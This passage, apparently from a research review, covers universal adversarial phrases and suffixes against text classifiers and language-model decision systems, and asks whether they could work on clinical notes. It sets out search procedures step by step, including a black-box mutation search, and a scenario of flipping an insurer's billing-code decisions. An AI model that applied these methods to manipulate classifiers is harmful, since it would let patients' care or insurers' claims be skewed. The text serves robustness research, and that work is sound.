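For a bag-of-words model, the gradient ranks the words exactly, so the search would return those with the most damaging weights. In a neural network, the gradient changes as one moves away from the current word, so its estimates for other words are only approximate. A lower-ranked word may work much better than the one with the best estimate, which is why the fifth step measures the real loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates per position improved their attack greatly. Keeping several phrases at once hardly helped with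 classification, so they kept only one for their word-level classifiers.

Restarting the search from different words led to a similar loss each time. Many phrases can therefore flip a model's classifications, so blocking just one gives little protection.

An attacker may not need any documents to find such a phrase. *Finding the Cheat Code* describes a version of the search that uses only the model's weights and random starting words. On film reviews, a five-token phrase lowered accuracy on positive examples from 93.6% to 9.6%. If the method also worked on clinical text, a hospital that had published a model trained on patient notes could not prevent the attack by restricting access to the notes.

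### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Wallace and colleagues built their phrases on one set of examples and tested them on another, so their figures show transfer to new documents. All the examples are general text. In one task, the model classifies sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. In the other, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The added word goes in front of the second sentence.

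| Task | Correct label | Added text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Film reviews | Negative | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Sentence pairs | Entailment | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Sentence pairs | Neutral | "nobody" | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Contradiction | "joyously" | 86.3% | 73.3% |

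For positive reviews this is an ASR of at least 66%. One word brought accuracy on them down to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The classifiers were recurrent and attention networks of a kind that BERT-type models have largely replaced, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. (Some of the phrases also fooled models that had played no part in the search.)

The film review result is the more convincing of the two because Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using any word on a published list of sentiment words. "Zoning tapping fiennes" contains no judgment of the film, so a person would find it odd but still read the review as positive.

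The sentence-pair result looks more dramatic but is much weaker evidence of error. If "nobody" is added in front of a second sentence such as "A man sleeps", a reader can't be sure that it still follows from the first. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a word chosen by hand, "spaghetti", lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 20%, and a word picked from a random sample, "zombie", lowered it to 0.2%. Since the randomly sampled word did nearly as well as one found with the gradient, the search explains little of the drop. The model may even be right, because a sentence with "spaghetti" added no longer clearly follows from the first one.

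*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language (2025)* applies the search to factual claims. Some of the phrases it found changed the claim's meaning, so that the "wrong" label became correct. To discourage this, the paper adds a second term to the objective. Another model rates how similar the claim is with and without the phrase, and the search tries to maximize that rating while fooling the classifier.

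In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) used two-word phrases to reduce a convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews to between 0.2% and 2.8%. After they discarded every altered review that a similarity model scored as too different from the original, accuracy was 28–30%. The attack was still strong, and in almost every case it was stronger than the three replacement attacks they ran under the same two-word limit. But automatic similarity scoring is a crude check, and it would be cruder in medicine, because many such models score "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" as very similar.

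### Phrases that read more naturally

A filter could easily catch "zoning tapping fiennes" by word frequency alone. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that its words occur on average 14 times in the review collection, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews.

Song and colleagues solve this by searching through sentences instead of words. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and can rebuild a sentence from such a list. A second network turns random numbers into lists that the autoencoder can decode into more or less English phrases. Song and colleagues put the phrase before each review, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the random numbers, and use it to adjust them. They keep the numbers within a fixed distance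 of their starting values, because the autoencoder produces gibberish farther out. After running 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, they choose the phrase that best balances low classifier accuracy with a good score from GPT-2, a language model used here to measure how predictable the wording is.

The more fluent phrases were somewhat less effective. With eight words, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%, compared with 16% for the older method. On negative reviews, accuracy fell to 9% with the newer method and 3% with the older one. The three words "combined energy efficiency" lowered accuracy on negative reviews to 20%. This is the best example in the paper because the phrase is ordinary English and expresses no opinion of a film.

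Paid online raters found the autoencoder's phrases more natural than the older method's, but less natural than untouched reviews. Shown one phrase of each kind, they preferred the autoencoder's 78% of the time and the older method's 11%. When the phrases were attached to reviews, the figures were 61% and 22%. In a separate test, raters saw one text at a time and called it natural 44% of the time for the autoencoder, 23% for the older method and 83% for untouched reviews.

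The raters were not asked for the correct label, so their ratings don't show whether a phrase changed it. This is a serious omission for sentence pairs. The phrase "some black women taking the photo last month" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to zero, but it also adds a claim to the second sentence that the first doesn't support, so a careful reader would stop calling the pair an entailment too. Fluent text is more likely than word salad to mean something, and so more likely to change the correct label. The conflict between making a phrase fluent and keeping the label unchanged would be greater in a clinical note.

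Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original word-by-word search and added two filters. The first admitted only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The second penalised phrases with high perplexity, those to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. The search retained 100 candidates per position and the five best phrases at each stage. Accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative reviews.

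On positive reviews this is far lower than the 27% that Song and colleagues obtained, because the phrases themselves express strong sentiment. The one for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one of those for negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". The search evidently had no list of forbidden sentiment words. A person who read "irredeemably disgusting garbage" at the start of a positive review might also be unsure what the reviewer thought. In the same setting, adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38, and the most effective of a set of random phrases ("pointless sooooo lifeless") lowered it to 0.11.

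Their defence holds up better. They attacked the model, trained it further on reviews with the new phrases attached and the correct labels kept, and repeated this for 100 rounds, which took about two hours. They report in the abstract that accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, so the classifier still mislabelled more than half of the attacked reviews. The results table gives the starting accuracy as 0.03, probably because that test used the search without the filters. Accuracy on clean reviews was 0.82 before the training and 0.84 after. Generating new phrases in every round is important. Zhang and colleagues note that image models trained against a fixed set of universal patterns became only marginally more robust, presumably because they learned to ignore only those patterns.

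Le and colleagues defend a classifier by planting certain words during training that push it strongly towards a label. An attacker's later gradient search leads to those words or near neighbours, and a second model, trained to recognise the planted words' effect on the classifier's internal output, flags the attacked text. When attackers didn't know about the planted words, this defence usually caught about 99% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones.

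### Unfair clauses in contracts

The closest test to a clinical one comes from law. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that flags clauses in terms of service that are unfair to the consumer. As in diagnosis coding, the text is specialised, experts assigned the labels, the dataset is small, one label is much rarer than the other, and the people who write the documents have a financial interest in how software classifies them.

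Xu and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, on clauses from 40 contracts. They searched for phrases on 40 other contracts and tested them on another 20, where about 400 of the 3,784 clauses were unfair. Without an attack, the classifier recognised 80.1% of the unfair clauses. The table shows the percentage it still recognised after they inserted phrases made only of whole words.

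| Length of phrase | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 58.4% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 5 words | 37.1% | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| 8 words | 13.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% |

The phrase's length mattered more than its position, but at every length it worked best at the beginning of the text. In the convolutional network for pathology reports, by contrast, adding the single word "breast" did the least damage at the beginning. Xu and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models attend more to the start of a text, but they did not test this.

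When the search could also use word fragments and the model's special tokens, the best phrase reduced accuracy to 12.8%. In the opposite direction, an eight-word phrase reduced accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 9.0%. The paper rounds these results to "10%" and contrasts them with the 1% that Wallace and colleagues reached. It attributes the gap to the small, unbalanced dataset.

The flips from unfair to fair are better evidence that the phrases fool the classifier than the flips from fair to unfair. The three-word phrase used on unfair clauses was "witness should testify", and the longer ones are similar courtroom language ("another witness seems thus admissible scope testify usc"), none of which makes an unfair clause fair. But the three-word phrase that flipped fair clauses to unfair was "not liable whenever", and a limit on the company's liability is the kind of term that makes a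 clause unfair. No lawyer relabelled the altered clauses, so some of the flips to unfair may be correct.

Xu and colleagues also built phrases without using a model. They looked for the words in the training contracts that appeared most often with the label "fair", using a measure that favours frequent words, and took the top eight: "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please". Adding these reduced accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%. A related measure that favours rare words gave a list including "berlin" and "android", which reduced accuracy only to about 76%. This rough control shows that eight out-of-place words do little harm by themselves. The first list reduced accuracy about as much as three words from the gradient search, and building it required only a copy of the training data. This suggests that a hospital needs to protect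 its labelled notes even if outsiders cannot access the model.

To test whether people would notice the phrases, the researchers showed 19 acquaintances sets of four sentences and asked which one had been tampered with. Participants were on average 21% more accurate and 19% faster when the phrase contained word fragments than when it used only whole words. When a phrase contained an obvious oddity such as "##assignabilityconsult", over 90% of answers were right. Leaving out the fragments barely weakened the attack (13.9% instead of 12.8% for the best phrase), so an attacker can make the phrase harder to spot with little loss of effect. However, the participants knew to look for tampering, unlike someone skimming a contract or a chart. With only 19 participants, the finer differences between phrase lengths and positions are also weak evidence.

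### What could differ in clinical notes

Searches of the web and PubMed found no study that runs this method on clinical notes. Universal attacks in medicine have instead targeted images. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* optimises one noise pattern to disrupt models that analyse microscope slides of colorectal tissue. The closest work on notes is the typo attack by Raja and Tuwani, which uses gradients to choose the words to misspell but runs a new search for each discharge summary. Each run over their 1,725 summaries took 8 to 16 hours, or roughly 17 to 33 seconds per summary. A universal phrase would need only one search and could then be added to further notes without another.

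Given the contract study, the search would probably work on short clinical texts, such as a triage note of a few lines read by a fine-tuned BERT model. Its success on longer documents is harder to predict. Three words added to a twenty-word review make up 13% of the result, but only 0.2% when added to a 1,400-word discharge summary. An attacker would need to add about 210 words to the summary to reach 13%. How much this matters depends on the model's design. Five added words were enough to flip the pathology network's output, but a model that averages over the whole text would dilute their effect.

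The shorthand and misspellings that Chang and colleagues describe in clinical text would make odd tokens somewhat less noticeable. But BERT-type models often split abbreviations and drug names into fragments, and a search that skips fragments to look natural would lose much of the medical vocabulary. A fluency filter based on GPT-2 would also work poorly on clinical notes, because GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web text and would score "s/p cabg x4" as gibberish. The attacker would need a language model trained on clinical writing.

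The experiments above also had only two or three labels, while the cancer reports had 25 and Raja and Tuwani's full collection had 8,921 codes. A phrase that must move notes with two dozen different correct labels to a single wrong one has to overcome a different margin for each correct label. As with the cancer names, the choice of wrong label would probably matter a great deal. Diagnosis coding may be easier to attack than the size of its code list implies, because many models make a separate yes-or-no decision about each code. An attacker who wants to add one well-paid code to every claim can aim the search at the decision for that code and ignore the others.

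The largest difficulty with clinical text is deciding which words to forbid. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues could download a list of sentiment words and exclude them. No such list exists for a diagnosis, where a drug, a laboratory value or the name of a ward can all be legitimate evidence. Without one, a search would probably return real symptoms of the wrong disease, much as the 2026 search on film reviews returned "disgusting garbage".

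## Short suffixes against language models used as classifiers

The classifiers in the film review and contract experiments could each do only one task. A prompted language model can do many, so one phrase might disrupt several tasks at once.

### Classification without task training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a developer can use these probabilities to classify text. The developer gives the model a document and a question, ends the prompt with "The answer is:", and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The more probable word becomes the label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no worked examples and four-shot if it contains four. Typed decision models generate no text and directly return a probability for each option the developer has defined.

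A language model can assign a higher probability to some label words than others even without a document. For example, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 after "The answer is:" alone. If adding a document raises that probability only slightly, to 0.6, dividing 0.6 by 0.5 gives 1.2, a rough measure of the document's contribution.

### A suffix learned as a mixture of tokens

Soor, Ghosh and Sur attacked three small language models that classify text by label words (*Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, December 2025). They sought a single suffix of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that would lower accuracy across five general-text tasks. They built it with white-box access to Qwen2-1.5B, then tested it on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B.

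Soor and colleagues let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, whereas the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues has to jump from one token to another. The search keeps a score for every token at every position, converts the scores into percentages, and gives the model the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. If a position is 70% a token with the vector (1, 0) and 30% a token with the vector (0, 2), the model receives (0.7, 0.6). No token has that vector, but the model can process it like any other. The percentages can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient smoothly.

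Before each step, the search adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the scores. The percentage for token v is then

P(v) = exp((score of v + noise) / τ) ÷ the same expression summed over all tokens

where τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the percentages spread. The noise makes different tokens dominate at different steps, which imitates drawing a token at random.

The search looks for a suffix that raises a calibrated loss, which is minus the logarithm of the ratio described above. In the example, the loss is −log 1.2, or −0.18. If a suffix lowers the probability of the correct "yes" from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio becomes 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.51. When a label has several spellings ("yes", "Yes.", "YES"), the search adds up their ratios before taking the logarithm. The no-document probability is the same whatever the suffix, so calibration can't affect the search when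 a label has one spelling, and otherwise only changes the weight of each spelling. Soor and colleagues nevertheless present calibration as a main advantage of their method.

Two further terms guide the search. An entropy term rewards mixtures spread over many tokens, so that the search does not settle early on a poor choice. A fluency term penalises sequences to which the language model assigns low probability. The search also excludes label words, so that the suffix cannot simply state an answer.

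When the search ends, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring token from the mixture at each position. This can weaken the attack, because that token's vector differs from the average that the search optimised. Lowering the temperature makes the mixtures more like single tokens, but Soor and colleagues lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the difference may have remained large.

### Accuracy drops and transfer to two other models

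The table shows zero-shot accuracy without the four-token suffix and the change in percentage points when the suffix is added. Every task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (source) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? | 91%, −17 | 71%, −29 | 45%, −2 |
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 83%, −6 | 57%, −14 | 57%, −9 |
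| Do the two sentences mean the same? | 77%, −28 | 73%, −45 | 73%, −41 |
| Yes-or-no question about a passage | 74%, −16 | 69%, −1 | 49%, −14 |
| Which solution to a physical problem works? | 64%, −6 | 48%, −1 | 55%, −3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 15 points on the source model, 18 on Phi-1.5 and 14 on TinyLlama. Overall, the suffix was about as effective on the other models as on the source model, but these averages depend heavily on the sentence-comparison task. Several of the other scores were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall.

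Suffixes of three different lengths lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by exactly the same amount on each of the first three tasks. The most likely explanation is that Phi-1.5 began to give the same answer to every text. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label would benefit only if that label was the answer Phi-1.5 gave.

Soor and colleagues did not test neutral text of equal length, but their comparison with older methods is a partial substitute. Four-token suffixes from three of those methods, including gradient trigger search, changed Qwen's zero-shot accuracy by no more than 3 points, so adding four odd tokens is not enough by itself to cause a large drop. Longer suffixes were not more effective. On film reviews, Qwen lost 17 points with four tokens and 12 with ten.

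According to the paper's abstract, the suffixes consistently lower the model's calibrated confidence in the correct label, but in the results that confidence rose in 33 of 45 zero-shot measurements. The paper also treats a fall as a sign of success in one place and a rise as a sign of success in another. A rise can still accompany a wrong answer, because the correct label's margin shrinks if the wrong label's score rises more.

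With four worked examples in the prompt, the four-token suffix lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points on Phi-1.5 and 12 on TinyLlama, but 25 on Qwen. Examples may protect a target model better than the source model. These figures need some caution because the film review and passage tasks show identical accuracy changes at all three suffix lengths on Qwen, and again on TinyLlama, which looks like a copying error.

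### Typed decision models

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026, is the first commercial typed decision model. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) describes how it works. The developer sends a document and one or more questions in separate fields. A "Choice" question asks for one of up to 255 options, a "Score" question for a position on an ordered scale, and a "Noul" question for the probability that a statement is true. Jev returns all the probabilities in about 0.3 seconds. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe trains it so that answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time.

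Commands hidden in a document can mislead an ordinary prompted model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether such commands also work on Jev. The tests added requests for a particular label, orders to ignore earlier instructions and a forged answer in Jev's format. None of these changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails, and the common commands also failed on nine other collections of documents. The separate fields may partly explain this.

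### Searching with probabilities alone

Liu and colleagues then use the answers to guide the attack. Their attacker has black-box access, can write only in the document, and appends a suffix of at most 32 tokens. Each target is a document for which "yes" is correct and Jev gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. The attacker searches for a suffix that changes the answer to "no".

It builds suffixes mainly from about 110 words and punctuation marks related to labelling, such as "category" and "answer", and excludes words that name the subject. For a question about sport, it cannot use "team" or "league". This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing which medical words to forbid, because adding "category" to a clinical note doesn't change the description of the patient. Nobody relabelled the altered documents, but a reader would almost certainly still classify a football report as sport.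 Liu and colleagues left film reviews out of their totals because added text could change a review's sentiment.

The search proceeds as follows.

1. **Mutation.** Start from a short text that worked on emails. In each round, make 64 variants of the best suffixes so far by replacing, inserting, deleting, swapping or copying words, adding random characters, or combining two suffixes. Each variant gets one to three edits, and more when progress stalls.
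2. **Selection.** Query Jev with every variant and keep the best 16. A suffix that flips the answer ranks above any that does not. After that, the ranking uses the probability of "no" minus 0.0025 per token, so a 10-token suffix at 0.40 beats a 30-token suffix at 0.43.
3. **Confirmation.** Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. When a suffix flips the answer, query it three more times and accept it only if at least two of those queries also flip.
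4. **Shortening.** Delete words one by one from right to left, and keep each deletion after which the answer still flips. Confirm the shorter suffix, or return to the longer one if it fails.

For a universal suffix, the search uses the average probability of "no" over ten documents. An attack on one email took about two minutes and cost about 10 cents for 2,000 queries. In a comparison on three emails, random edits without feedback never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07. The full search flipped one of the three, but so did a simpler search that kept only one suffix at a time.

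### Results on nine collections of documents

Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 20 documents in every collection. They also built one suffix per collection and tested it on 30 documents not used in the search (24 for the newsgroups).

| Documents | Question | Average tokens | ASR, one search per document | ASR, one suffix per collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | Is it about a person? | 15 | 65% | 57% |
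| News | Is it about sport? | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | Is it about a company? | 66 | 5% | 63% |
| Community questions | Is it about sport? | 86 | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | Is it about chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific preprints | Is it about computer science? | 261 | 40% | 10% |
| Newsgroup posts | Is it about space? | 283 | 55% | 42% |
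| Human rights judgments | Does it concern torture or inhuman treatment? | 2,163 | 15% | 57% |
| Full scientific preprints | Is it about computer science? | 2,831 | 5% | 50% |

The separate searches flipped the classification of 58 of 180 documents (32%), and 50 of those flips recurred in at least six of ten new queries. The universal suffixes flipped 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 49%), while a neutral note flipped none.

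Surprisingly, one suffix for a whole collection did better overall than suffixes tailored to single documents. The difference in query limits probably explains much of this. A universal search could try 5,000 suffixes on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries, while a separate search stopped at 2,000. Most of the successful separate searches needed more than 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the limit.

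Many of the flips were narrow. With a universal suffix attached, the average probability of "no" was between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the collection. A developer who sent every uncertain answer to a person would probably catch many of these flips. But the search stops soon after the probability passes 0.5, and an attacker could continue it to try to get a more confident wrong answer.

### One suffix on other tasks

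Each collection has its own question and documents, so moving a suffix to another collection usually tests transfer to both a new task and new documents. Liu and colleagues tried all 72 combinations. The attack success rate averaged 18% and reached 50% in only 11 of them.

The suffix built on full scientific preprints was far more effective than the others. It flipped 90–100% of the news stories, encyclopedia entries, patent abstracts, preprint abstracts and newsgroup posts, and 45% of the human rights judgments. Those six results account for roughly two fifths of all the flips in the 72 tests. It flipped only half of the preprints in its own collection. Those are the longest documents, so the search may have had to find an unusually strong suffix to affect them at all.

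All of this transfer is between tasks within one model. Liu and colleagues did not test their suffixes on any other model, so their results do not show that the suffixes would work on one.

Transfer between tasks could still help a doctor's office that can't test phrases on an insurer's model. If the insurer used Jev, the office could buy access to Jev, build a suffix on its own documents and questions, and add it to a real claim. That would be a zero-query attack on the insurer's application, although the office would have queried the underlying model thousands of times. The attack could fail if the insurer used a different version of Jev or another type of question.

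Whether a suffix works depends heavily on the type of question. In five collections, the suffixes that flipped Noul answers left the answer to an equivalent Choice question correct for all 150 documents. A new search aimed at Choice answers found different suffixes, which flipped 22 of 60 Choice answers on encyclopedia entries and patents but only 2 of 60 Noul answers. Switching to a Choice question might stop an existing suffix, but an attacker can search for a new one that works against Choice questions.

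### Label words and word order

Most of the universal suffixes resemble a garbled question about whether the negative label applies. Liu and colleagues retested each suffix along with altered versions to find out which parts matter. For each change, the percentages below exclude suffixes it did not apply to.

| Version of the suffix | Documents flipped |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| Label word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
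| Label word deleted | 0% |
| The word "question" deleted | 4% |
| Same tokens in a different order | 0% |
| Label word alone | 0% |
| Starting text, before any search | 0% |

The shuffled version is a better control than the neutral note because it has the same tokens as the original. Its failure shows that neither the tokens alone nor the extra length causes the flips. The suffixes do not seem to work as commands, since explicit commands had no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev treats the question-like fragment as evidence about the question it has to answer, and that the label word determines the direction of the flip.

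They also tested a plausible defence, in which the developer's question warned Jev that the document was untrusted and told it to ignore any instructions inside. With the warning, flips rose from 122 to 155 out of 264. They fell from 42 to 7 in four collections but rose from 80 to 148 out of 150 in the other five.

The warning contains the words "question", "label" and "output", which appear to complete the pattern. After the researchers deleted "question" from the suffixes for three of the five collections, the suffixes no longer flipped any answers without the warning, but they flipped 76 of 90 when it was included. Liu and colleagues did not test a warning that avoids those words, so one might still help.

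### Jev on medical decisions

None of the nine collections is clinical. The newsgroup collection includes a group on medicine, but the correct answer for its posts is "no", and the attack did not target posts with that answer. Two other studies tested Jev on medical decisions without attacking it.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Jev with 21 other models on 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the datasets in each group.

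| Type of decision | Jev 1.13 | Jev 1.14 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and where to seek care | 55.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Diagnosis, management and coding | 74.9% | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| Errors and risks in medical text | 59.8% | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| Vital signs and other measurements | 35.9% | 39.4% | 58.1% |

Jev was competitive when the evidence was mainly text, scoring above 94% on one coding dataset and on one diagnosis dataset built from hospital records. It did badly with numbers. On fetal heart monitoring it was right 21–28% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 53.5%.

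Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared Jev 1.13 with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI. The two scored about the same on questions about research abstracts (78.4% and 78.2%). Jev scored lower on examination questions (74.8% against 82.7%) and much lower on difficult published cases (59.8% against 82.4%).

Du and colleagues also tested one kind of robustness by renaming the answer options, reordering them, or replacing a multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question for each option. About 6% of Jev's individual answers changed on average, but the changes roughly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy changed by less than half a point. An attacker's suffix, by contrast, pushes answers in one direction. The test also left the documents unchanged, so good results on it are weak evidence of resistance to an adversarial phrase. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho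 ran each test once, with the options in their original order, and did not add adversarial text either.

Du and colleagues recommend separate yes-or-no questions because they make Jev's probabilities a better guide to which answers to trust. Among the most confident 5% of decisions, accuracy was over 99% with this method and about 95% with ordinary multiple choice. But the universal suffixes flipped yes-or-no answers most easily. A suffix that lowers the probability of every diagnosis by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, so the danger may be smaller when the software compares several diagnoses than when it makes a single yes-or-no decision about one billing code.

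Jev may also be easier to flip in difficult clinical cases than Liu and colleagues' figures suggest. Liu and colleagues attacked only answers with a probability of at least 0.8, whereas Jev's chosen answer had an average probability of 0.70 in Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's difficult cases. Sending uncertain answers to a clinician would be a weak safeguard in those cases, because even answers with a probability of 0.9 or more were wrong about a quarter of the time.

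Giving Jev a way to decline doesn't help much. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 17 of the 162 examination questions where that was the correct answer. A hundred of those questions were about an organ that does not exist, and Jev chose that option for only ten of them.

TypeSafe itself lists irrelevant findings, numerical data and multi-step reasoning among Jev's weaknesses. Ordinary but irrelevant clinical details might therefore mislead it even without an adversarial suffix.

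## Irrelevant and invented details in clinical cases

Medical conversations and records contain many details that have no bearing on the diagnosis, such as a relative's illness, a joke or a nervous turn of phrase. Several studies have measured how much such details change a language model's answers when nobody has searched for the most damaging wording. These results are a baseline for adversarial phrases, because a suffix that took thousands of queries to find is not very interesting if an ordinary irrelevant remark does as much harm.

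### Distracting sentences in exam questions

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one clinically irrelevant sentence to each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer. In one version, the term has a non-medical meaning ("The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer"). In the other, a person or animal other than the patient has the condition, such as the patient's aunt or the aunt's fish.

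Like the word "breast" added to a report on a colon tumour, each of these sentences contains a term from a wrong label. But each question has its own sentence, so none of them is a universal phrase.

| Models | Accuracy lost, non-medical meaning | Accuracy lost, someone else's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Open, general | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Open, fine-tuned on medical text | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |

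Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Models that scored higher on the unaltered questions generally lost less, and proprietary reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were the most robust. Both are more than a year old, so the strongest current models may well lose less.

In one case that GPT-4o got wrong, a boy with urinary symptoms had joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o's written reasoning described the joke as a hint, and the model chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, even though the same reasoning included the fact that such a virus does not typically cause urinary infections. Exam questions contain few irrelevant sentences, so a model may have learned to treat everything in them as a clue. A similar joke in a long patient record might have less effect on the same model.

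Some of the accuracy loss may come from adding any text at all. In a separate test, Vishwanath and colleagues gave the models relevant excerpts from a standard textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. Accuracy changed by −10.3 to +1.9 points, depending on the model, and on average the excerpts lowered it only slightly less than the distracting sentences did. They report no control with neutral text, which would have measured the effect of added text directly.

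Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

### Choosing the most damaging sentences

*EXCISE* (2026) describes a harder version of the test called MEDQA-TD. It adds the same two kinds of sentence, but each one is meant to lead the model to a specific wrong answer. The researchers selected the sentences using GPT-OSS-120B as a reference model because its weights are public, so they could read the probability it gave to each option. It also answers 91.4% of the unaltered questions correctly when it reasons, so a wrong answer usually comes from the added sentence rather than a gap in its knowledge.

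Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on each kind of sentence, 9 to 20 points more than they lost on the original benchmark. They chose the targeted wrong answer 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before. The original sentences also used terms from wrong answers, so the selection probably accounts for much of the extra loss. An unselected sentence lowers an open model's score by roughly 10 points, and a selected one can lower it by two or three times as much.

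The added sentences appear to leave the correct answers unchanged. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently judged 100 of the altered questions, and neither found one where the added sentence changed the correct answer. Practising doctors would have been better judges, but most of the attack studies checked less carefully than this.

### The same patient in different words

A patient can describe the same symptoms calmly, dramatically or with a lot of hedging. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences change language models' triage decisions, and had physicians judge the same cases. The benchmark has 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, with 7,356 judgments from ten physicians and 226,191 responses from five language models. The cases include medical questions posted on Reddit, cancer patient summaries generated by GPT-4,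 and short descriptions like those in medical exams.

For each case, the physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The correct answer to each was the majority vote of three physicians who had read the original version.

GPT-4o produced up to four rewrites of each case:

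- **Gender swap** turns "28F" into "28M" and "he" into "she". The researchers first excluded cases with terms related to sex, such as pregnancy or prostate cancer.
- **Gender removal** replaces "man" or "woman" with "patient" and uses "they".
- **Colourful tone** adds a few words such as "really" and "very".
- **Uncertain tone** adds a few words such as "maybe" and "I think".

The two gender rewrites mostly replace words, while the two tone rewrites mostly add them. Only the Reddit posts and the cancer messages have tone rewrites, because the other cases contain no text written by patients. The Reddit posts therefore allow the fairest comparison of all four rewrites. The table shows accuracy on those posts, averaged over the three questions.

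| | Original | Gender swap | Gender removal | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 78.2% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 57.9% | 55.4% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 70.3% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

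On the original posts, GPT-4o did slightly better than the physicians. It lost 5 to 10 points on the rewritten posts, while the physicians lost 3 to 5. Qwen and DeepSeek lost 12 to 18. MedGemma's score changed the least, but it started lowest. Across all the original cases, MedGemma and DeepSeek did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

The physicians' drop in accuracy probably has little to do with wording. On the original posts, each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answer, which raised their scores. Their answers to the rewritten posts didn't have this advantage, so their accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if the rewrites had no effect on them.

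The physicians may also have been less consistent than they appeared. Gourabathina and colleagues state that no physician saw two versions of the same case, but three physicians judged each version, and nearly every Reddit post had five versions. That makes about 15 judgments per post from a panel of ten, so some physicians must have seen a post more than once. Anyone who remembered the first version may have repeated their answer.

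Surprisingly, Qwen lost between 12 and 15 points under every rewrite, whether GPT-4o had changed "F" to "M" or added "maybe". Almost any edit may be enough to change Qwen's borderline decisions, or the rewritten texts may have differed from the originals in some other way. Having GPT-4o rewrite the posts without changing gender or tone would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Cases on which the physicians did not change their minds

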